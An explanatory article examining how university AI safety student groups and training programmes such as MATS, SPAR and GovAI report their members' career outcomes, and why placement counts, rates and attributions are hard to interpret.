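# Career outcomes of members of student AI safety groups

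## What student groups do and what counts as a career outcome

A student AI safety group is a student-run university club whose members study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and how people might reduce them. These risks range from misuse, such as help with building a biological weapon, to humans losing control of systems more capable than themselves. Some groups focus on technical research into why AI systems behave as they do and how to make them safer, while others focus on policy, security, or the welfare of AI systems. Much of what they do is typical of academic clubs, such as reading sessions, visiting speakers, and free dinners. But many groups also hope to change what their members do after university. *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship*, a call for applications to a scheme that funds and mentors organisers, gives the aim as preparing organisers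 and their members "for careers in the field". It is hard to say whether the groups achieve this, partly because people define success differently.

The groups are young and have multiplied quickly. A Washington Post story, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), reported groups on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe. By autumn 2025 Kairos, the nonprofit that runs the Pathfinder Fellowship, described a worldwide network of nearly 100, and its fellowship round that season had 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries. AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups*, a July 2026 appeal for new founders, counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities. These counts go out of date quickly because groups lapse when their organisers graduate and sometimes restart.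 For example, the Initiative listed the University of Pennsylvania as having no group, and within weeks Hazem (2026), in *Help re-start AI safety at UPenn*, was looking for people to revive the one there.

### The route from campus to job

Ruth, an invented example, is a second-year computer science student who has read a few worrying articles about AI. In September she applies for the introductory course run by her university's AI safety group. Many groups call this course a fellowship, though it is closer to a seminar. At MIT AI Alignment, it runs for eight weeks at two hours a week and assumes no background in AI. Small cohorts discuss where AI is heading, the evidence that AI systems can pursue aims their developers did not intend, and approaches to safety and policy. Some groups, such as the Virginia AI Security Initiative, run separate courses on safety and policy. Ruth may not get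 in. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative received 244 applications for its technical and policy courses in autumn 2025 and accepted about 80 people.

After the course Ruth applies for membership. At MIT the application takes about an hour, and the group's board reviews each one individually. Members get 24-hour access to an office, free computing power for experiments, and a place in research discussions. The *Membership Application* for CAISH, the group at Cambridge in Britain, describes a similar arrangement, with regular meetings where members read papers with visiting researchers.

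In the spring Ruth joins a research project inside the group or goes on a retreat. The MIT group and AISST, its counterpart at Harvard, run a joint weekend workshop every semester. The blogger edwardf8, who attended in 2026, described the workshop in *Are we cooked?* as one of a few events that take people who have already shown interest through a reading group and sharpen their focus by surrounding them with like-minded people.

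Ruth now applies to a training programme, a selective research or policy programme outside the student group. SPAR, a remote mentorship programme run by Kairos, typically takes 5 to 20 hours a week and accepts people with no research experience. MATS is full-time, harder to enter, and often leads to a job in the field. A student drawn to policy might instead spend June to August in Washington on a supervised research project, like the participants described in *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) from GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI. After a programme like these, Ruth takes a job.

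In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv estimated that fewer than 20% of people who took the Georgia Tech group's introductory course became engaged members, although more than 90% of its organisers and engaged members had taken the course. The following year, the group's technical cohorts finished at about half their starting size, while its policy cohorts kept 85% of their members. According to the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, people who have just finished the course generally don't meet the standard for a programme like MATS, few professors work on safety, and there is no obvious next step. The organisers set up six projects for these people and expect two to produce publishable work. Of roughly 40 people who joined cohorts for a demanding technical curriculum, two still work with the group.

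Many people also take the stages out of order. Glenn Matlin was already a doctoral student in computer science when he used the Georgia Tech group's course to prepare an application to MATS, according to the university's own news story (Georgia Tech, 2026). He now recruits undergraduates from the group for his research. The founder of George Washington University's AI policy group took an online course and interned at a small nonprofit before the campus had such a group, according to *Reflections on building an AI policy student group*. A University of Chicago organiser, commenting on Yixiong and Parv's post, mentions three students there who left college because they expected powerful AI soon and wanted to affect it in time.

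Estimates of how long the transition takes vary. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative says it is not uncommon for top talent to go from vague interest to a full-time post in 6 to 12 months. The Chicago organiser estimates three years or more for a very junior student, with an early research project saving about a year. These estimates are compatible because they describe different groups. A count of outcomes made a year after the course will include the fastest movers but miss most of the rest.

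### Four destinations and the cases between them

Training programmes are the earliest and weakest career outcome that groups report. A place lasts weeks or months, and a SPAR place may take one day a week alongside a degree. Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Safety research outside these labs includes work at universities, at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and at nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI models can do. Policy jobs are in government, legislatures, and think tanks such as RAND.

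Groups often count different kinds of outcomes together. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative reports more than 15 members "placed" since its previous update, including both paid fellowships and full-time roles. Its list of destinations includes MATS, METR, the Georgia House of Representatives, Meta's alignment team, and grants from the funder Coefficient Giving. The list is fairly impressive for a student club, but it does not show how many of these members have permanent jobs.

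Several common outcomes fit none of the four neatly.

- **A PhD.** A doctorate in machine learning can be five years of safety research or have nothing to do with safety, and only the topic settles which. Even the topic can leave doubt. Georgia Tech features a first-year student, Ishan Khire, who joined the group, took its course, and through connections made there began research with a faculty member on predicting the structure of proteins. He did find research through a safety group. Whether he found safety research is less clear.
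- **An internship.** It resembles a training programme more than a job, and counting it as a job inflates the total.
- **Organising a group.** 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a career-advice nonprofit, treats recruiting and training other people as an AI safety career in its own right. On that view a salaried post at Kairos is a job in the field. A student who runs the weekly dinners has yet to leave campus, and a group that lists its own organisers as successes is partly counting itself.
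- **A non-safety job at a frontier lab.** This is the case with the most at stake. A tally by employer scores it as a success. Yet the job may be capabilities work, whose main aim is to make AI systems more powerful, and some people who worry about AI regard that as adding to the danger.

People who study AI safety disagree about which employers belong in the field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* tried to count everyone working on AI safety. A researcher objected in a comment that it counted 25 full-time staff at his own centre, when perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. He also saw no reason to include Google DeepMind but not Anthropic and OpenAI. With disagreements like these, two student groups with identical alumni could easily publish very different career outcome numbers.

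### How many, what share, and because of whom

Even if everyone agreed on which destinations count as career outcomes, three separate questions would remain, which announcements tend to conflate: how many members entered the field, what share of members that was, and how many entered because of the group.

The number of members who entered the field is the easiest figure to produce and the least informative on its own, since a large group will have more successes than a small one even if it is no more effective.

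A student group's placement rate can vary threefold depending on who is counted as a member. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative accepted 169 people onto its introductory courses in 2025–26 and reports 50 to 100 active members. Fifteen placements are about 9% of those accepted, or 15% to 30% of active members. These percentages are not quite right, because some of the people placed had joined in earlier years. Membership is also loosely defined. Of the 169 people accepted, 27 were not students, and MIT AI Alignment admits people from other institutions in the Boston area.

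How many members entered the field because of the group depends on its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group. Ruth, for example, now works at a safety nonprofit. If she would otherwise have become a software engineer at a bank and never thought about AI risk again, the group redirected her. If she would have found an online course two years later and ended up at the same nonprofit, the group accelerated her, and its impact is two years of her work. If she had already applied to MATS before her first meeting, the group may not have affected her career. The group's list of placements would include her in the same way in all three cases.

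Nobody can observe what would have happened without the group, so people often express its effect as a probability. For example, BlueDot Impact teaches online courses on AI safety and has nearly 1,000 former participants in full-time safety roles. 80,000 Hours argues that if the courses made each of them around 10% more likely to join the field, that is equivalent to being directly responsible for nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption made for illustration, and at 1% the same calculation would give about ten careers.

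More than one organization can also claim the same outcome. Matlin's student group and MATS can both accurately include his place at MATS in their figures, so adding those figures together would count him twice.

Comparing members with other students can overstate a group's counterfactual impact, because people who join already differ from those who do not in ways that affect their outcomes (a selection effect). If 9% of the people on a course enter AI safety and almost nobody else in their year does, the course may not have caused the whole difference, since a student who gives up an evening a week to discuss AI risk was already more likely to work on it. Organisers see this in their own groups. Almost everyone at the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative who has completed a competitive programme, or seems likely to stay in the field, expressed interest in AI safety early on. In the comments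 on Yixiong and Parv's post, one organiser guessed that fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who volunteer for the group's research lack earlier exposure to technical research.

The groups may still have an effect. An interested student may need someone to tell them that the field has jobs, and one reader of the Georgia Tech group's 2026 account wrote that the group had played a substantial part in their move to full-time safety work. But because of selection, the difference between members and everyone else cannot be taken as the size of that effect.

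### Who wants the figures

Organisers want career outcome figures to help them decide how to spend their time. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative dropped its technical cohorts after seeing that only two of 40 people had stayed. The figures also bear on some organisers' own choice between running a group and working on AI safety directly. Yixiong Hao, the group's co-director, told Georgia Tech that running it offers more leverage than direct work because it can persuade capable people to take up neglected work. A count of placements cannot confirm this, because it doesn't show what those people would have done without the group.

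Funders have to choose between student groups and other uses of their money. Open Philanthropy, then the main funder of student groups, handed most of that funding over to Kairos in 2025, citing Kairos's track record of supporting them. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since committed $50 million to Kairos (2026), which is building a shared database of programme participants and hopes it could also track what such programmes achieve.

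Students face a smaller version of the funders' choice. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative acknowledges that starting a group takes a great deal of time and that the students best suited to it are often busy with other ambitious plans. Students who spend a term booking rooms and arranging speakers lose time for research, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how many people like Ruth the group would redirect.

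Critics have the opposite worry about the same figures. The Anchorage Daily News described colleges as a recruiting ground for idealistic talent and said many of the groups' leaders received money from a single funder. 80,000 Hours, which itself steers people into the field, concedes that such efforts can push someone towards less useful work than they would have done otherwise. It also notes that some people think the field has done more harm than good so far, for instance by advertising AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development. Critics who hold that view would see a long list of alumni at frontier labs as bad news, especially if the group had led them to work there.

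## Counts published by the groups and their supporters

Most student AI safety groups do not publish how many of their members went on to work in the field. The groups at Georgia Tech and the University of British Columbia (UBC) each give one number, with little detail. The groups at Harvard and MIT publish papers, membership totals and the names of employers. The largest count comes from Kairos, which funds student groups but also runs programmes for people who have never belonged to one.

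### Georgia Tech and British Columbia

The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative reported 15 or more placements for 2025–26, which it called "an outlier year", and named thirteen destinations. Eight of these are training or funding. Seven are fixed-term programmes (MATS, SPAR, ERA, Astra, Pivotal, and the Anthropic and Horizon fellowships), and one is grant money from Coefficient Giving. The other five are METR, Meta's alignment team, the Georgia House of Representatives, and two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A student could have gone to any of those five as an employee or a summer intern, so the number of permanent jobs could be as low as one.

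One of the group's two detailed success stories is Parv Mahajan, who joined the organising team within about a week of a dinner with its co-director. He did the Astra fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR, so he may account for two of the thirteen names. The other is Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student who used the group's course to apply to MATS. He is now on an extension of that programme and is starting his own organisation. Whether this counts as a job in AI safety depends on the definition.

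It is also hard to tell how unusual the year was, because Yixiong and Parv gave no placement count in their account of 2024–25. They reported 16 course cohorts of six to eight students, or roughly 100 to 130 people. The following year the group accepted 169, and a larger intake would lead to more placements even if each member's chance of being placed had not improved. A Georgia Tech news story also lists RAND and the UK AI Security Institute among the places the group's alumni have gone, but it covers everyone since the group began in 2022 and gives no numbers.

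Lucy and Josh, who founded UBC's group, counted the people they knew and reported in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that about seven former participants now actively work in AI safety. Around 50 people took part in the group's programmes in its first academic year, 2024–25. Seven out of 50 is 14%, which is higher than the 9% of accepted applicants that Georgia Tech's group placed in its outlier year.

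Yet the UBC founders were much gloomier. Josh had expected more members to pursue careers in the field, and participants' stated career intentions had barely changed during the course. The comparison with Georgia Tech also probably makes UBC look better than it should, because Georgia Tech's group counted paid fellowships and full-time roles, while the UBC founders counted people "actively working in AI safety" and admitted in a footnote that they had never decided what that meant. With only 50 participants, a difference of three people would also change the rate by six percentage points.

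Before the year began, the founders had hoped that within two years at least four people would be working on AI safety because of the group. The count of seven exceeds four, but it does not show whether the group was the cause. Lucy and Josh guess that the group played a part in at least some of the seven decisions. One of their anecdotes shows why they are careful. Lucy got talking about AI at a dance class with a man who already knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience. He came to the group's events and later won places at MATS and on the Anthropic fellowship. A count of former participants who did well could fairly include him, but he might well have won both places without attending any events.

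### Papers, logos and membership totals

MIT AI Alignment advertises more than 300 active members, more than 1,300 people on its Slack messaging channels, and 43 papers by members and alumni. It also names organisations that members have worked with. None of this shows how many members got jobs. The Slack figure includes anyone who followed a link to join, whether or not they stayed involved, and the membership figure is not limited to MIT students.

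Harvard's group, which has used the names HAIST and AISST, shows on its website the logos of organisations where members have gone on to full-time employment. It does not say how many members each logo represents. The group adds that the logos do not imply any current affiliation, so some of those members may have left.

Anyone can look up the papers a group credits to its members. *AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* (2024), by Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, credited the group's members with more than 24 technical papers and governance works since the start of June. Undergraduates led or contributed substantially to many of them. But nine of the roughly 25 works it described came from two members who already had doctorates. Claudio Mayrink Verdun was a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, and three of his papers were about MRI scans. Samuel Marks already worked at Anthropic. The group was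 open about both men's positions, but over a third of the works don't show what Harvard students go on to do, because they came from established researchers.

Membership totals are just as hard to compare. In its first months in 2022, the Harvard AI Safety Team had more than 15 active members. Nearly all were "seriously considering" careers in AI safety, which is an intention rather than an outcome. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 2023 that the group had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, with about 50 more students taking its course. MIT's current figure is 300, but without a shared definition of an active member, it is impossible to say how much of the difference is growth.

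Oxford's student group, OAISI, runs a two-week technical bootcamp called ARBOx. *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026) lists places where the bootcamp's alumni have gone, including MATS, Anthropic and the safety research nonprofit Redwood Research, but doesn't give the number who went to each or the total number who attended. James Lester, who worked on admissions and evaluation for two rounds, wrote of the bootcamp's "strong placement record" in an online discussion where the evidence was four participants who had gone on to further programmes. Even if this record is strong, the alumni would be a poor guide to the careers of ordinary OAISI members, because the bootcamp turns away many qualified applicants, looks for people who already know some AI safety, and admits people from outside Oxford.

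Several other well-known groups do not appear to publish a count. Stanford AI Alignment appears to publish none, although part of its stated mission is to accelerate students into AI safety careers. Berkeley's group received $227,000 from Open Philanthropy, according to the foundation Good Ventures, but there is no public tally of where its members went. Cambridge's group had paid full-time leaders by 2025, when Harrison (2025), in *[Apply] What I Love About AI Safety Fieldbuilding at Cambridge*, tried to recruit another. He described what made the work worthwhile but gave no career figures. The Wisconsin group's most visible number is the attendance at a symposium it helped to host, which Robey, in *Researchers, policymakers gather to decode the future of AI*, put at more than 150 people. In the Netherlands, AI Safety Initiative Groningen describes its aims and teaching but does not appear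 to publish a count.

The most detailed count from outside the English-speaking countries comes from EffiSciences, a French nonprofit with four employees and about 20 volunteers, so it is not quite a student group's count. *Introducing EffiSciences’ AI Safety Unit* (Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, 2023) reviews a year of courses, hackathons and talks in French universities. These reached 700 students, of whom 30 (about 4%) were already steering their careers towards AI safety. In the nonprofit's best programme, a ten-day residential bootcamp, 16 of the 36 participants (44%) became highly involved.

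Dana and colleagues also weighted each person by how much they were doing and how much of it was due to EffiSciences, which the student groups did not do. They converted 43 highly engaged people into 23 full-time equivalents, and attributed 7.4 of these to the bootcamp. This gives a fairer picture than counting each person as one, but the weights are the organisers' own estimates, and "highly engaged" could mean writing blog posts or studying. The tally also includes the unit's own founders and volunteers.

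### What to divide by

A placement rate varies even more when it can also be calculated as a share of applicants or of people who finished the course. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative received 359 applications for its introductory courses in 2025–26, and, judging by attendance, roughly 100 of the people it accepted stayed to the end. Each rate below uses the same 15 placements.

| Divided by | Number | Rate |
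|---|---|---|
| Applications to the courses | 359 | 4% |
| People accepted | 169 | 9% |
| People who finished (estimate) | about 100 | 15% |
| Active members, if there are 100 | 100 | 15% |
| Active members, if there are 50 | 50 | 30% |

A group could therefore accurately report that it places either one in 24 of its applicants or nearly one in three of its members. Georgia Tech's case is not unusual. When Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment ran a joint course in autumn 2022, more than 230 people applied, about 130 enrolled, and about 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote up the term. If ten of those 60 had gone on to become researchers, they would have been 4% of the applicants and 17% of those still attending.

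The number of people accepted is a better base for judging a course than the smaller denominators, because the organisers fix it before they know how anyone turns out and because they spend money on everyone they accept, including on dinners. One reason to exclude people who drop out is that they seem not to have received whatever the group offers, but those who stay were also the keenest to begin with. A dull course that drove away everyone except the already committed would have an excellent placement rate per finisher. A funder who wants to know what a whole group achieves also needs to count people who never took the course.

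A placement rate should also count only people who are included in the denominator. Mahajan is counted among the placements, but he was already an organiser in 2024–25, so he cannot be one of the 169 people accepted the following year. Dividing the placements by the ten members of the group's executive board gives an impossible rate of 150%.

BlueDot Impact, which is not a student group, avoided the problem by settling its list of people before looking for their outcomes. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers all 342 people who were offered a place. BlueDot first checked their applications and found that 18 of them (5%) were already working on AI safety. A student group could do the same with a spreadsheet, as long as somebody kept it after the organisers graduated.

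### Kairos's count of around 80 people

Kairos (2026) reported that around 80 people had entered full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes. It published the count in its announcement of a $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

Kairos based the figure on its records of everyone who had been through its programmes. It used an AI agent to search for information about these people and identify those who now seemed to hold full-time AI safety roles. Staff then checked each result to confirm that the person had the job and that Kairos would consider the employer a mission-aligned organisation in AI safety or policy, a standard it describes as a relatively high bar.

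Kairos calls the result conservative, and as a count of people it probably is. The manual check can only lower the number, because staff remove people the agent wrongly included but never see those it missed, such as researchers with no web page. The rules also leave out part-time researchers, people still in training programmes, and anyone whose employer Kairos has not approved. Most of Georgia Tech's placements might be excluded by these rules. However, Kairos has not published its list of approved organisations, so outsiders cannot check how strict it is or whether safety staff at every frontier lab count.

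The figure is based on a strict definition of a job, but that does not establish who deserves credit for the jobs. Kairos writes that it was the main route into the field for "a very large fraction" of the 80. It has some grounds for saying so, because it tends to meet people early, many of the 80 had dealt with no other AI safety programme, and it surveys participants before and after. But it acknowledges that this claim is harder to be sure of.

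The count of 80 also doesn't measure how student groups are doing, because it pools all of Kairos's programmes. SPAR is by far the largest and is open to people anywhere, including some who left university long ago. In autumn 2025 Kairos had 309 SPAR participants and 65 student organisers on the Pathfinder Fellowship. It has since taken over a series of career workshops and started a residency for generalists, who run projects and organisations instead of doing research. The Pathfinder records cover only the people who run student groups. A student who took a group's introductory course and went straight to a think tank would be missing from the 80, even if Kairos had helped fund the group.

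Kairos did not give a rate. The count of 80 would be 21% of the 374 people in those two programmes in autumn 2025 alone, but it also covers other rounds and programmes, so the true share must be lower, perhaps much lower. A low share need not be disappointing for a part-time programme open to beginners, particularly when many participants joined too recently to have found a job.

### How quickly people start

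Kairos also shortened its estimate of how long its top early-career participants take to have an impact, from about one to three years when it started in 2024 to around five to nine months now. If powerful AI arrives within a few years, as some people expect, a student who needs three years to start may start too late. Kairos had considered moving much of its effort away from students for this reason, but it now plans to expand its support for university groups.

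The new estimate covers only the people whom Kairos considers most promising. Kairos says this subset is hard to define precisely but might be the top 10% of SPAR participants and the top 30% of Pathfinder organisers. In autumn 2025, that would have been about 31 people from SPAR and 20 from Pathfinder. Ordinary members of student groups are in neither set, so the estimate is not evidence that they will find a job in nine months.

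Kairos attributes the change mainly to urgency. It sees more people leaving university early or giving up well-paid jobs to retrain quickly. This is plausible, but measuring recent participants can make the move look faster than it is, because those who will take longer have not yet found jobs and are left out. Suppose ten people finish a programme in January, three find jobs by September, and the other seven will take two years. A measurement taken in September would cover only the three who took less than nine months. Kairos does not explain whether it allowed for this. The estimate would also be too short if people who move quickly come to seem more promising.

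I'd guess the best students are moving faster than they were in 2024, but by less than the difference between these two ranges.

### Missing people and good years

Every count depends on finding people after they leave, and the direction of the error depends on how the organisers treat those they cannot find. For example, a group with 100 former members might trace 60 of them and find 24 working in AI safety. If it counts the other 40 as having left the field, it will report 24%, which is too low if any of the 40 are doing safety work. If it leaves them out, it will report 24 out of 60, or 40%. The true share could be anywhere from 24% to 64%.

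It is probably nearer the bottom of that range, because the missing people are not a random sample. Someone who works at METR has more reason than someone who went into insurance to mention their job online, attend conferences and answer messages from the old group. BlueDot's staff searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blog posts for signs of safety work, which are easiest to find for people who are proud of it. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of training programmes, covers only people who list the programme on LinkedIn, and a person who has changed direction may well have deleted that line. The seven people known to the UBC founders could instead be an undercount, since a participant might have found a job in the field without telling them.

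Talent Commons, a shared database that Kairos is building, would help with this. Kairos is piloting it with several American organisations that train or recruit people for the field. It holds information about programme participants and job applicants who have agreed to be included, and they can see their profiles, add to them, or opt out. Its main purpose is to help employers find candidates. If it also works as a tracking tool, student groups would no longer have to search for their alumni one at a time, and two programmes could see that they were both counting the same person. People who lose interest in AI safety will still be the most likely to opt out or stop updating their profiles, so the database could have the same gap that *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has because of LinkedIn.

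A group that reports its best year will usually look better than it is, because exceptional years are partly luck. Georgia Tech's organisers called their year with 15 placements an outlier, so multiplying that figure by the number of student groups in the world would probably overstate the total. Groups with no placements to report may also publish nothing, which would make the published figures as a whole too high.

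A rise in one group's numbers may be part of a rise across all groups. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos reports that many applicants cited recent AI news as their reason for interest. The same news could explain some of Georgia Tech's rise. Comparing several groups over the same years would help test this, but too few of them publish counts.

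Lists that never remove entries are also biased upward. Harvard's page keeps an employer's logo after the member leaves, whereas Kairos looked for people who currently hold a role. A member who spent one year at a safety nonprofit and then went to business school would count in Harvard's list but not in Kairos's.

### Who gains from a good figure

Student groups use their members' successes to recruit. Yixiong and Parv advised other organisers to build a brand, partly by naming the people and organisations they had worked with, because a good reputation brings in applicants and resources. They said the Harvard and MIT groups did this best. The founders of the UBC group suspected that members did not see AI safety careers as attainable partly because the group lacked impressive alumni. A page of logos may therefore help a group recruit even if it provides almost no evidence about members'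 career outcomes.

The groups and their supporters also have a financial reason to report good outcomes. Kairos explains in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* that many groups have depended on it for funding and mentorship since it took over Open Philanthropy's support for student organisers. Kairos itself depends on Coefficient Giving, and it published its count of 80 in a post that also advertised ten jobs. Coefficient Giving is not neutral either, because its capacity-building team funds this kind of work and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a member of that team recalls moving to it full-time partly because they felt its work was several times more impactful than the funder's technical safety grants.

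These figures can be too high even if the people publishing them are honest. They decide what counts as a role, whom to look for, and whether the result is worth publishing, and each time the more favourable choice is also the more convenient one. Some organisers report disappointing results too. The Georgia Tech organisers published the failure of their technical cohorts alongside their placements, and the UBC founders headed one section of their account "Despite the interest, we're not seeing much action".

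## Where people go after training programmes

Training programmes publish better data on careers than student groups do, partly because they know exactly who took part. But their data cover only the later stages between campus and a job. MATS participants have already passed a selection process that most student group members never attempt, so their outcomes are a poor guide to what happens to a typical person on an introductory course.

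Many participants in training programmes never belonged to a student group. MATS and SPAR do not appear to publish the share who did, and GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and the *Alumni outcomes* web page of ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, do not include this figure. MATS says it looks for people whom traditional pipelines might overlook, including policy professionals who have worked on national security or nuclear weapons. Some of them probably left university before it had an AI safety group.

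We can't tell how much of a training programme's success involves student groups without knowing what share of its alumni came through them. Suppose 75 of every 100 MATS alumni work in AI safety, and those who came through student groups are as likely to do so as the rest. The groups would have supplied 15 of the 75 if 20 of the 100 alumni came through them, but 45 if 60 did.

### Nine programmes and 647 profiles

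*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has the widest dataset. Christopher Clay went through the profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine programmes, which he chose because he thought they could lead directly to a job. MATS accounts for about a third of the profiles, and GovAI and ERA together for almost another third. The rest come from Pivotal, Talos, Apart, PIBBS, Tarbell and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

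Clay found that 80 people (12.4%) had done another AI safety fellowship before the one he studied, and 72 (11.1%) did another afterwards. He seems to mean programmes such as SPAR or AI Safety Camp, not the introductory courses that student groups call fellowships. He concluded that most people arrive from outside the usual sequence of fellowships. His figures don't show how many of them came from student groups, which could be nearly all or almost none.

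The larger programmes differ in where they fall in a career.

| Programme | Profiles | Did an earlier fellowship | Did a later fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |

One in five ERA participants went on to another fellowship, compared with about one in 14 at MATS. A student group that lists a place at ERA among its placements may therefore be counting someone who will go on to apply for another fellowship. The percentages for later fellowships are probably too low, because the dataset includes people who were still on their first programme when Clay checked.

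Clay thought it inefficient that over a tenth of alumni do a second late-stage fellowship. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a fellowship combines mentorship with money for changing career, and that some people need six months of this while others need three. The commenter is probably right about many individuals.

Clay found 13 people in the dataset who had gone directly from SPAR to MATS, a route Ruth might take. They make up 6% of the MATS profiles. The true figure may be higher, since someone who spent a few hours a week on SPAR might not list it on LinkedIn. Even so, only a minority of MATS participants seem to come this way.

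Clay's data on jobs are weaker than his data on fellowships. He had no formal definition of working in AI safety. He used AI tools to extract information, then made a quick, subjective judgement about each person, which he described as "eyeballing it a bit", and he asked readers to treat the results as directional. When one reader was surprised by how many people he judged to be in the field, Clay replied that MATS had found a very similar proportion among its own alumni, which would put his figure near 80%. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because a third of his profiles are MATS alumni and the two figures therefore partly describe the same people.

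When another reader asked how many alumni were at frontier labs, Clay estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at one outside its safety teams. That figure could include lawyers, policy staff and safety researchers whose profiles don't mention safety, so it isn't a count of people doing capabilities work. Job titles at these companies often don't show what someone works on. One MATS alumnus who was about to join an alignment team at Anthropic gave the job title "Member of Technical Staff", which an engineer making models more powerful could also hold. Clay didn't say how many alumni were on safety teams, so his estimate doesn't show how many went to frontier labs in total.

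### What MATS reports about its alumni

MATS has followed its alumni for longer than most programmes. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four rounds, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control, meaning research on getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend or on keeping them safe if they don't. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS combined the two groups and reported that 78% were working on alignment.

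Those 29% greatly affect what the figure means, because an independent researcher may be living on a grant that lasts a few months. One respondent had found short-term grants too stressful after years of applying for safety jobs. Only 54% of respondents had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer, so at most about 25 of the 72 had accepted a job this way. Kairos's count of people in full-time roles would leave out many of the alumni whom MATS counted as successes.

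More than half of the alumni did not reply. If none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, the true share would have been about 36%. That is very unlikely, but 78% was probably somewhat too high, since such counts tend to miss people who leave the field.

In the same survey, one respondent (1.4%) worked on capabilities. MATS had originally published 7% and corrected it after finding that it included two people from a later round. Two more had replied after the cut-off date. Counting them would give three people out of 74, or 4%, but MATS thought this would be misleading because it would include late replies only from people in capabilities work.

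MATS also published how the three described their jobs. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a model. Another did "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic. The third was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, at an incubator run by Entrepreneur First. ERA lists one of its alumni, who is at the same incubator, as actively working to reduce risks from frontier AI. Two people at the same incubator could therefore be counted differently, one under safety and the other under capabilities, depending on who classifies their work.

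In its latest figures, from the call for applications for winter 2027, MATS reports 631 alumni and says that 75% of those who graduated before 2026 are working in AI safety or security. It also says that 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. When MATS was recruiting for its ninth round, it said that 80% of the alumni who had graduated before 2025 were in the field, and that more than 200 were at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, RAND and METR. It repeated the 80% figure for the same group when it advertised its autumn 2026 round.

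The share of alumni working in AI safety may have dropped from 80% to 75% because the newer figure includes 2025 graduates, who had had less time to find work, rather than because people are leaving the field. If these graduates made up a third of the total and the share among older alumni had stayed at 80%, about 65% of the new graduates would be in the field. The figures also depend on whether MATS counts people on its own funded extension, which 75 of the 98 participants in one recent round went on to do. The announcements don't make this clear or give the number of alumni who are independent researchers.

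The clearest figure on capabilities work comes from a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026). The commenter, who appears to work at MATS, wrote that in its long-term career data, eight alumni are in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. If that ratio and the 75% describe the same group, about 9% of alumni are in capabilities jobs and 16% are doing something else. MATS had 446 alumni at the start of 2026, so 9% would be around 40 people.

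The newer ratio of eight to one is much less reassuring than the 2024 survey's, which was 56 respondents in alignment work for every one in capabilities work, or about 19 to one with the two late replies included. The ratios may differ because people in capabilities jobs were less likely to answer the survey, because some alumni have since moved from safety to capabilities, or because MATS classified some jobs differently from the people who held them. Eight to one is the better figure for assessing these programmes today, because it is newer and seems to rest on MATS's own tracking of careers instead of on whoever replied.

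Clay's estimate of around 30 people at frontier labs outside safety teams fits this reasonably well. If 9% of the 218 MATS alumni in his dataset were in capabilities jobs, that would be about 20, leaving ten or so from the other eight programmes. Several of those programmes train people for policy or journalism, and their alumni would be less likely to build models.

### Policy programmes

MATS is mostly a technical programme. Only about 10% of its research was on governance at the start of 2026, so evidence on policy careers has to come from other sources.

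According to GovAI, about 60% of its former fellows hold a longer-term job in AI governance one year after the fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields. MATS reports a higher figure, 75%, but uses a broader definition. It counts anyone currently working in safety or security, including people who graduated years ago, while GovAI's 60% excludes people who moved into other kinds of AI safety work. GovAI's figure would be higher under MATS's definition, but nobody outside GovAI can calculate by how much.

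The 60% figure is also mostly based on people who did the fellowship when it was much smaller. GovAI took 81 people in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, and few of them could have been out of the programme for a year when it published the figure. (The director's introduction to the same report puts the 2025 total at 74.) GovAI received 18,000 applications that year, or more than 200 for each place. With so much competition, many of those who got in would have had good prospects without the fellowship. Most student group members who apply to GovAI can expect to be rejected, however good their group is.

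GovAI names some of the places where its 2025 participants went, including the UK AI Security Institute, the US Senate and think tanks such as the Foundation for American Innovation. The list also includes Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so a policy fellowship can also lead to a frontier lab. GovAI does not say how many participants went to each place, but it has now built its first full database of alumni careers, which should let it publish a breakdown.

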